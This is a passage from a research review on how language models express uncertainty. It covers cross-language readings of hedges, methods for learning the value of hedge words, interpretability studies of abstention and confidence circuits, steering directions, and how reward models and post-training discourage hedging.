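A hedge may also convey a different degree of confidence when translated. Terranova and colleagues studied this in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. GPT-5 mini answered multiple-choice questions with different levels of confidence, and the researchers selected 80 answers in each language. They recruited ten native speakers per language to judge the lowest and highest chance of being right that the model seemed to give each answer.

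Even a single reader does not attach an exact number to a hedge. When readers were asked for a range, their ranges averaged 22 points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. Different readers' ranges usually overlapped, but for 11% of the answers they fell into separate groups. These splits were most common in Japanese, where they affected a quarter of the answers. One of these Japanese answers means roughly "I can't say for certain, but it may be A". Readers seemed to disagree about whether this double hedge conveys almost no confidence or only moderate doubt. In English, "I guess d" divided readers similarly.

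The largest differences between languages were at the two ends of the scale. Japanese speakers rated the most confident answers lower than speakers of any other language did. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident answers higher, but one level up, English and German speakers gave higher ratings than Italian and Hindi speakers. For moderately confident answers, only two of the 21 pairs of languages differed significantly.

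Culture may not explain these results, because speakers of different languages rated different phrases. GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set of answers in each language, so its most confident Japanese answers may have been weaker than its most confident English ones. The groups were also small. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, only seven Hindi speakers remained.

Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in all seven languages. They compared four measures of confidence, one of which used the human ratings to convert the model's hedges into probabilities. Averaged over the four measures, calibration was best in English, although the gap between English and French was too small to rule out chance. The models were also more accurate in English, which explained part of the calibration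 advantage but not all of it. The remaining effect of language was clear for hedges in particular.

Even so, hedges were not very informative in any language. When five of the models answered questions without seeing the options, their hedges separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

### Learning a word's value from the model's answers

Human ratings show how readers are likely to interpret a hedge, but a model's answers may be right more or less often than the hedge implies. Duan and colleagues tested this by prompting models to include expressions of uncertainty in every answer. They gave the models a list of expressions, beginning with "definite", "certain" and "virtually certain", and told them to report which ones they had used. The experiment therefore cannot show which hedges a model would choose on its own, or whether it would hedge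 at all.

The researchers gave each expression its value from the human table and averaged the values when an answer contained several expressions. The resulting scores predicted better than chance which answers were right in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound slightly more confident than its right ones.

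Duan and colleagues then developed VOCAL, a method that learns a value for each expression from how often the answers containing it are right. Suppose "likely" is the only hedge in ten answers, of which seven are right. VOCAL looks for the value c that makes these outcomes least surprising, which means minimizing

−7 ln c − 3 ln(1 − c)

The minimum is at c = 0.7, the share of correct answers. When answers contain several expressions, VOCAL adjusts all the values together so that their averages predict the outcomes as well as possible.

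Many expressions are too rare for this to work reliably, so VOCAL also pulls the values of similar expressions towards each other. It measures similarity by overlapping sequences of three units, presumably letters. This is risky because opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely", or "certain" and "uncertain", share most of their letters.

VOCAL learned its values from 300 questions per dataset, and using them raised GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.41 to about 0.6. VOCAL also beat two measures calculated from token probabilities in five of six comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72. Values learned from one model also worked fairly well for other models on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. Once VOCAL has learned the values, it can estimate confidence from a single answer.

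The values of individual words are much less convincing. This table compares some of them with the human averages:

| Expression | People | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.677 | 0.88 | no value |
| "Very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 | no value | no value |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 | no value | 0.997 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.710 | 0.72 | 0.908 |
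| "Not completely confident" | no value | no value | 0.76 | 0.003 |

Duan and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4o column that models use these words with different meanings than people do, but the values vary too widely to reflect meanings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. For the same model, "not completely confident" goes from 0.003 in medicine to 0.76 in science. It is more plausible that there were too few examples than that the model uses "highly likely" for its worst answers. The lists also contain words that are not hedges, such as "because", "choice" and "important".

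The scale is another problem. The values in the GPT-4o list are all multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers stretched them to fill the range. If so, the 0.000 for "likely" means that it ranked last among the listed expressions, not that every answer containing it was wrong.

Duan and colleagues also write that models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do, but none of the learned lists they publish includes the word. The closest evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's "may be" and "could be" have values above 0.99 in medicine, compared with about 0.5 for people, but the value for GPT-4o's "might have" in science is 0.000.

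Some of their examples show how a prompt that requires hedges can mislead a reader. When asked how to bring on a sneeze, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the accepted answer, looking into sunlight, in all five of its ordinary replies. With the hedging prompt, it gave the same advice but said it was "not completely confident". The model may have added the phrase only because the prompt required a hedge.

### Whether a model has its own code

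A word's value in VOCAL depends on how often the model is right. Liu and Cohan instead ask whether a model uses a hedge at a consistent level of intrinsic confidence, even if people would understand the word differently. If a model said "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, its use of the word would be unusual but still informative.

They define marker internal confidence as a model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses a given hedge on a given task:

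marker internal confidence = sum of confidence in sentences with the hedge ÷ number of such sentences

Suppose a model uses "perhaps" in four answers about films, and its confidence in them, measured as the share of repeated answers that agree, is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The marker internal confidence of "perhaps" is the average, 0.75, well above the human average of 0.478. If the model later uses "perhaps" in two more answers about films, with confidences of 0.65 and 0.85, 0.75 is off by 0.10 each time. If it uses "perhaps" in two answers about law, with confidences of 0.3 and 0.5, the average error is 0.35. The word would have a fairly stable meaning in answers about films, but a user could not assume it meant the same in answers about law.

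Liu and Cohan measured such errors for 13 models on 11 datasets, with the models' reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The prompt told the models to hedge their answers precisely, with no more than one hedge per sentence. The researchers counted only hedges that appeared at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker in its own right. They also ranked each model's markers by confidence on every dataset and compared the rankings. These are the results for five of the models:

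| Model | Error on the same task | Error on a new task | Agreement between rankings | Agreement without the no-hedge case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The error grew for all 13 models when the researchers applied a hedge's value from one task to another. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on the same task and from 0.12 to 0.29 on a new one. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but GPT-5's error on new tasks was as large as that of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

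The values for Qwen3-32B on questions about obscure people and works (PopQA), hallucinations (HaluEval) and science (SciQ) show what this means for a reader.

| Hedge | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

This model's answers are more stable when it uses "possibly" about science than when it uses "probably" about an obscure film. A reader judging its certainty would therefore learn more from the subject than from which of the two words it used. This pattern is common. In eight of the 13 models, the correlation between the value of a hedge and the model's accuracy across datasets averaged at least 0.6.

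Liu and Cohan also found that different hedges have similar values on the same dataset, and they conclude that models struggle to tell their hedges apart by confidence. On SciQ, for example, the four hedges in the table differ by only 0.10. But the model's confidence may not have varied much. If a model is sure of nearly all its answers and the prompt tells it to hedge anyway, every hedge will usually accompany a stable answer. The researchers point out that confidence generally covered the full range on each task, but a few unstable answers are enough to produce that range. On HaluEval, the same model's "probably" and "possibly" were 0.43 apart, so it can sometimes use the two words quite differently.

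Most models ranked their markers in a similar order on different datasets, with correlations of 0.68 or higher, but the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. It dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A ranking can look stable across datasets because one item in it never moves. Suppose a model's unhedged sentences always have the highest confidence, but the order of its three hedges is random on every dataset. The correlation between two such rankings would be 0.6 on average, even though the choice of hedge conveys nothing. For most of the models, then, the presence or absence of a hedge is a more dependable sign of confidence than the particular hedge used.

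The figure of 0.27 may still be too pessimistic about the most common words. Liu and Cohan list the values of six hedges that Qwen3-32B used on all 11 datasets. "Might" and "possibly" have the two lowest values on ten of the datasets, below "probably", "likely", "presumably" and "apparently". This order is roughly what an English speaker would expect. Small random differences can easily change the ranking of hedges with nearly equal values without mattering to a reader.

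Individual answers can also differ greatly from these averages. Qwen3-32B's "uncertain" had an average confidence of 0.35 on PopQA, but the model's confidence was 1.00 when it wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade. GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae. Liu and Cohan's method counts "often" as a hedge, but here the word is part of the claim about oceans and, like Lakoff's "sort of", need not signal doubt.

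Liu and Cohan repeated the test on four models with a metacognitive prompt adapted from *MetaFaith*. The hedges' values moved closer together in all four, and in Llama 3.1 8B their relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Such prompts raise cMFG, but in this test they did not make the models distinguish more clearly between their hedges.

### Hedging without a request

Duan and colleagues and Liu and Cohan both told their models to hedge, so their results do not show what the models do when a user simply asks a question. Tao and colleagues compared the two situations. One prompt asked for an answer of at most one sentence. The other added an instruction to hedge if uncertain. The researchers converted the wording of each answer to a confidence score with their small model. These are some of the results on SimpleQA:

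| Model | AUROC, no request | AUROC, asked to hedge | ECE, no request | ECE, asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

When the prompt didn't ask for uncertainty to be expressed, most models' wording was almost no guide to whether their answers were right. Adding one sentence to ask for it made the wording much more reliable for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B, but hardly helped for GPT-5. These GPT-5 results come from a setting with almost no reasoning. With about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, its wording became more reliable under both prompts.

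Tao and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models are aware of their uncertainty but need prompting to express it. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 support this, but the AUROC figures do not measure hedging alone, because "I don't know" counts as an answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore raise its AUROC by declining questions it would have got wrong. This probably explains GPT-5-mini's 0.76 without a request, since Kalai and colleagues found that the model declined 63% of SimpleQA questions. On a set of easier questions from real users, its AUROC without a request was only 0.54. ECE, which excludes abstentions, still improves for four of the five models, so better hedging must account for part of the gain.

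These scores measure tone, not how many answers contain a hedge. Few studies count hedges directly. Their results range from no hedges in the one-sentence answers that Yona and colleagues studied to hedges in about a quarter of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues examined. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often chatbots hedge in longer replies, such as medical or legal advice.

The human-rated datasets cannot be used to make such an estimate either, because the researchers asked for a fixed number of answers at each level of confidence. They also cannot be used for a comparison with how often people hedge in their own writing. Duan and colleagues suggest that people often combine several hedges, while models typically use one at a time. Liu and Cohan's results are consistent with the claim about models. When they removed the limit of one hedge per sentence but still asked for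 hedged answers, three models used only slightly more than one per sentence on average.

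## Studies of what happens inside the model

When a model gives a definite answer to an unanswerable question, it may contain no sign that information is missing, or it may contain one that has too little effect on what it writes. A better prompt or further training might connect an existing sign to the wording, but no prompt can make the model hedge in the right places if there is no sign. Researchers cannot tell which is the case by collecting repeated answers or using judge models, so some examine the model's computation, mostly in small models whose inner workings are public.

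### Components and how researchers test them

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a few dozen layers. Each layer has components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens, such as the name in a question, to the current one. Another component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's list separately. Both kinds of component add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token that could come next. Because the components all add to the same list, researchers can estimate how much each one raised or lowered a token's score.

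Numbers in the list rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as the name of a famous athlete. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found features by training a transcoder, a more readable stand-in, to imitate the model's MLPs.

Suppose a feature is active whenever a question concerns an obscure person, and the model usually declines such questions. The feature might cause the model to decline, or it might only respond to rare names. If researchers switch it off and the model starts inventing answers, the feature must have had some influence. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It can still mislead, because removing almost any component disturbs a model a little, so careful studies also switch off random components for comparison.

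### The balance between answering and abstaining

In September 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured which way a model leans just before it writes its first word. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The measure is

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

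If "Paris" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 11, the margin is 3 and the model leans towards answering. A negative margin means it leans towards abstaining. The margin's sign matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases. However, the margin cannot detect hedging. "Possibly" counts as the start of an answer, and "I" counts as the start of an abstention even if the model continues with "think it was 1961".

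The researchers tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the questions were unanswerable, because nobody knows the answer, because the accompanying passage does not contain it, or because the researchers had removed a necessary document. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. These models therefore contain a usable signal that an answer is missing.

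Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on these errors, but the opposite error was about as common. On average, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, so the signal is imprecise in both directions and not simply biased towards answering.

To find the components responsible, the researchers gave each candidate an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They tuned the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure make up the commit-abstain circuit, which typically contains about 5% of all components.

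Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early components push the model towards answering and later ones correct this too weakly. The best evidence is a running total of the components' contributions across layers. The total favours answering through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions that the model correctly declines, and on those questions it then drops sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then falls too little to make the model decline.

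The interventions fit this account less well. The researchers sorted the circuit into "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" components and switched off each group. The table gives the share of all test questions on which the model changed sides:

| Group switched off | From abstaining to answering | From answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

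Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer much more often, the opposite of the expected effect. Strengthening either group of components had the expected effect. At up to three times their normal strength, the commitment-promoting group raised the share of unanswerable questions answered from 30% to 42%, and the abstention-promoting group lowered it to 20%.

The way components are labelled probably explains the odd result. The gates respond to whether a component raises the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not to whether it raises or lowers the margin overall. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. Their method labels it abstention-promoting, although it always pushes towards an answer, and most strongly when the question is unanswerable. By the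 same rule, "commitment-promoting" components may contribute much of the model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of question. Switching them off reduced the AUROC by 0.17 on average, against 0.07 for random components. It remains plausible that the model makes a late correction that is often too weak, but doubtful that the circuit divides into two opposing groups.

### Reading the circuit to make better decisions

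Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. These are the averages over the ten models:

| Outcome | Model's own margin | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 29.6% | 24.5% |

The last figure for the network follows from the other two, since half of the questions had answers. Most of the 12.2-point improvement came from abstaining less often on answerable questions, and the network still failed to flag about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. The network also had an advantage because its cutoff was tuned, while the margin's was fixed at zero. Better information also contributed, since the AUROC, which does not depend on the cutoff, rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

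The same kind of network did no better than the margin when it was given randomly chosen components, so the circuit holds information that most components lack. HaMI, an existing detector that uses a broader range of the model's activity, was right 79% of the time. On two sets of questions not used in training, the circuit-based network beat the margin by about 7 points.

Some of the errors in this study are debatable. One passage said that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament. When asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as an unsupported answer, but the reply corrects the question's false premise and would help a reader more than "I don't know".

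### Does confidence drive abstention?

A signal of doubt is useful only if it affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. The models first had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer. They then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

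GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When a fifth option let it abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers measured this confidence before the model could abstain, so the new option cannot have influenced the measurement.

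The researchers ran a causal test on Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and calculated the difference in average activity between the two sets. On new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without any change to its activity. Adding the difference while the model processed the questions lowered this rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

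Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence and most of the rest to a change in how the model acts on it. But they had selected the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of the abstention option. The difference in activity may therefore represent a preference for answering over abstaining rather than confidence in the answer. Their analysis of the effect also measures confidence with these two probabilities, so confidence was almost certain to account for a large share of it. The first-round predictions are less dramatic but avoid this circularity.

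A model's confidence can drive its decision to abstain even when it poorly predicts whether an answer is correct. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Nguyen and colleagues' figure of 0.81 is for detecting whether a question has an answer. Models may be better at detecting unanswerable questions than at detecting facts they have misremembered, although the two studies used different models and formats.

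### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for the features that influence Qwen3-4B's wording in the box puzzles, where the model sometimes wrote that a pencil "is" in a box when the pencil only might be there. They ranked features by how much their activity differed between settled and unsettled puzzles and by how much they pushed the next word towards "is" or "might".

Confident wording came mainly from a broad set of features active in both kinds of puzzle, while a small set specific to doubtful wording produced the expressions of doubt. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model uses confident wording by default unless the smaller set is strong enough to override it.

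To test this, they increased the activity of the 20 most important uncertainty features on puzzles where the model had been wrongly certain. These are the results at three times normal strength:

| Format | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 32 of 34 |
| Answering or saying "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| Giving a score from 1 to 5 | 1 of 241 |

On puzzles that the model had correctly hedged, suppressing the same features reduced its accuracy from 99% to zero. Neither suppressing the 20 main certainty features nor changing random features affected confident wording. In the second row of the table, features that the researchers had selected for their effect on words such as "might" also produced "I don't know".

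The corrections would be harder to make in practice, because the researchers boosted the features only where they already knew the model was wrong. In a separate test on everyday questions, the boost also weakened statements that needed no hedge. When asked whether someone could start a fire with kindling, the model changed from "can" to "could". The effect was larger for improbable actions, so the features respond somewhat to how likely something is.

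Numeric scores hardly moved because the model gave the top score a probability of 0.95 on average, more than the boost could overcome. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied such scores in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and compared the model's activity as it rated each version. They traced the inflated scores to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. This group was similar across different sets of questions.

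Adjusting ten of these components lowered Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020, which is nearly perfect calibration by that measure. A weaker adjustment had a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). A model that was right 20% of the time and rated every answer at 20% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The stronger adjustment may therefore have worked largely by lowering all the scores, without making them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

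### Declining as the default

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the transcoder method, seems to contradict the finding about Qwen3-4B. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could not find a definite record of him, but it answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, which allows the model to answer.

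To check this, the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the fact. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, but when asked for one by the better-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active for Karpathy, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline to name a paper by him too. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives another example of recognition without knowledge. When prompted in Arabic, Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing its recognition features still affected the answer.

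The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer the question about Jordan. The mechanism is probably real but only part of what determines whether Claude answers.

### Do the findings conflict?

"Default" means different things in the two studies. In Qwen3-4B, it means that confident wording needs no features of its own, while in Claude it means that the "can't answer" features stay active until something suppresses them. The models were also given different tasks. The box puzzles contain no unfamiliar names, and their sentence-completion format gave the model no natural way to decline. The question about Batkin called for a one-word factual answer, which left little room for hedging. A single model could decline questions about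 unknown people by default and sound certain whenever it answers.

The two studies overlap more when Qwen3-4B could say "I don't know", but its many wrongly certain replies even then do not suggest a strong tendency to decline. This may be because a pencil and three boxes are familiar things, so a mechanism that checks for familiarity might not react. The models' different post-training is another possible explanation. Neither study ran both kinds of question on one model with the same method, which would show which explanation is right.

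Nguyen and colleagues' results are closer to Anthropic's, since both concern abstention. The known-name mechanism might explain some of the unsupported answers. Many of the unanswerable questions came with passages about named people and places, and recognising these could suppress the "can't answer" features even though the necessary fact was missing. The measurements also differ, because the margin analysis counts only a component's direct effect on the first output token, while features that are active early may work through later components. The models also declined 29% of answerable questions, so they do not simply answer by default.

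Declining by default seems to be part of the assistant role that post-training creates. When the researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". In Gemma, recognition features that other researchers had found in the base model also affected whether the chat version declined, so post-training may reuse a signal the base model already had.

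In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in a model with no post-training. They trained a small model on Classical Chinese texts and gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones. The model's average perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds a text, was 31 for the real events and 75 for the invented ones. Yet phrases such as "do not know" appeared less often after unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than after familiar ones (8.3%).

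The model picked up this pattern from its training texts, in which officials often begin a confident answer with the polite formula "this foolish minister does not know". The difference in hedging is only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. High perplexity also shows only that a text is unusual, which doesn't establish that the model treats the event as false. But the researchers found no suitable hedging in seven English and Japanese base models either. Of the eight models, five besides the Chinese one predicted real events better than invented ones. Learning to predict text can thus produce an internal difference between real and invented events without linking it to words of doubt.

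### A direction for doubtful wording

Most of this research concerns abstention. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied the wording of answers more directly. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to express uncertainty, and a larger model scored how doubtful each reply sounded. The researchers then found a direction in each model's internal activity by subtracting the average for the most confidently answered questions from the average for the most doubtfully answered ones. Adding this direction made replies sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on others.

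The doubt expressed in the replies was only loosely related to how much the answers varied in meaning when a question was repeated. The correlation averaged about 0.3 in the three smaller models and 0.6 in Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the mismatch is harmless because it comes from cases where the model consistently declined to answer.

Ji and colleagues used the direction to bring the two closer together. When they detected a likely error, they added doubt in proportion to the gap between the variation in the answers and the doubt in the wording. The table shows the average results on three sets of short factual questions, before and after:

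| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers | Right answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 0% → 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 0% → 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 0% → 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 0% → 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

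The intervention reduced confident errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers by one or two percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, most of the drop in confident errors came from declining more questions, and only about a third came from hedging wrong answers. Hedged answers were rare before the intervention, so the direction may largely represent the difference between answering and declining.

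The direction reduced confident errors more than random changes of the same size did, but its advantage was larger on real user questions than on TriviaQA. On real user questions, the direction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, while a random change lowered it to 35.2%. On TriviaQA, the direction lowered the rate from 23.3% to 19.0% and a random change lowered it to 20.1%, so most of the benefit there did not depend on using that particular direction.

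## Training experiments that change how models hedge

Training changes the model itself, unlike adjustments to its internal activity, which affect its wording only while they are in place. The usual post-training seems to discourage hedges, but researchers have designed training that teaches a model to hedge, state its confidence as a number or decline to answer.

### How reward models score hedged answers

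Chat models will learn to avoid hedges if the reward models used to train them give hedged answers low scores. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. It scored plain answers highest, at 4.03 on average, followed by answers with an expression of certainty at 0.82 and hedged answers at −1.86.

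In the preference data behind the reward model, Zhou and colleagues also found hedges slightly more often in rejected texts (5.02%) than in preferred ones (4.47%). The comparison did not isolate pairs that differed only in a hedge, so the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways. When the researchers told GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to express their certainty, base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and models trained on human preferences did the reverse.

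In the same year, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias in favour of high numbers. They attached different confidence scores to identical replies, and the reward models consistently rated the version with the higher score above the other, even when the reply itself was poor. One of their remedies retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

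reward = s + 2 × (s − average s) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here s is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, and the average is over recent replies. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the reply scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

Both remedies gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B better factual calibration than ordinary preference training did. The benefit carried over to new questions, since the training prompts came from a general collection and the tests from six separate datasets. But the models stated their confidence as numbers, and the experiment does not show that they would also use words like "probably" more accurately.

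Later reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". This is a cleaner test than counting hedges in preference data, because only the wording differs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each reward model picked the right answer when that answer was hedged. The last column gives the drop after a correction that removes the direction for hedging from the reward model's internal activity.

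| Reward model | Loss before correction | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The newer models lost more accuracy, but the bias may not have grown, because the old DeBERTa model was poor at recognising right answers and so had less accuracy to lose. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a leaderboard of reward models, scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one on only 46% of MMLU questions. When both answers were wrong, the unhedged one usually scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

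Some preference for direct answers is reasonable, because a needless hedge makes a right answer less useful. The preference should weaken when the reward model has not identified the right answer, but before the correction it hardly did. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of the right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had identified that answer, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. After the correction, the figures fell to 65% and 34%. The correction did not reduce the reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark. However, Fein and colleagues did not train a chat model with the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether the correction would improve hedging.

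Developers sometimes penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write image captions, where it could earn a better score by hedging everything. The researchers set an allowance of hedges that grows with the caption's length. Each "possibly", "maybe" or similar phrase beyond it cuts the reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges reduce it by about 39%. The penalty applies whether or not a hedge is justified.

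### Effects of each training stage

Post-training can also change a model's confidence without changing its wording. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied these confident errors by 10 to 35. In Mistral 7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366. Confident right answers also increased in that model, but the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%.

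Confident errors in Tulu 3 increased at every stage of training, from 0.28% of answers in the base model to 1.16% after training on example conversations, 2.79% after preference training and 3.83% after training in which a program rewards correct results. *MetaFaith*, however, had found that Tulu 3, when asked to hedge, did so slightly more faithfully after each stage. Both findings could be true, since a model can get better at following instructions about wording while its token probabilities become less reliable.

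Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors after post-training to changes in the models themselves rather than to the chat format of the prompts, but their figures don't clearly support this. When they gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, the increase shrank by about half in Mistral 7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. Post-training therefore raised confident errors even without the chat format, but much of the increase appeared only with it.

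When the researchers asked again, the post-trained models repeated about 68% of their confident errors. Among highly confident answers, agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 in Mistral 7B and 0.52 in Qwen3-8B. Improving faithful calibration would therefore leave most of these errors unhedged.

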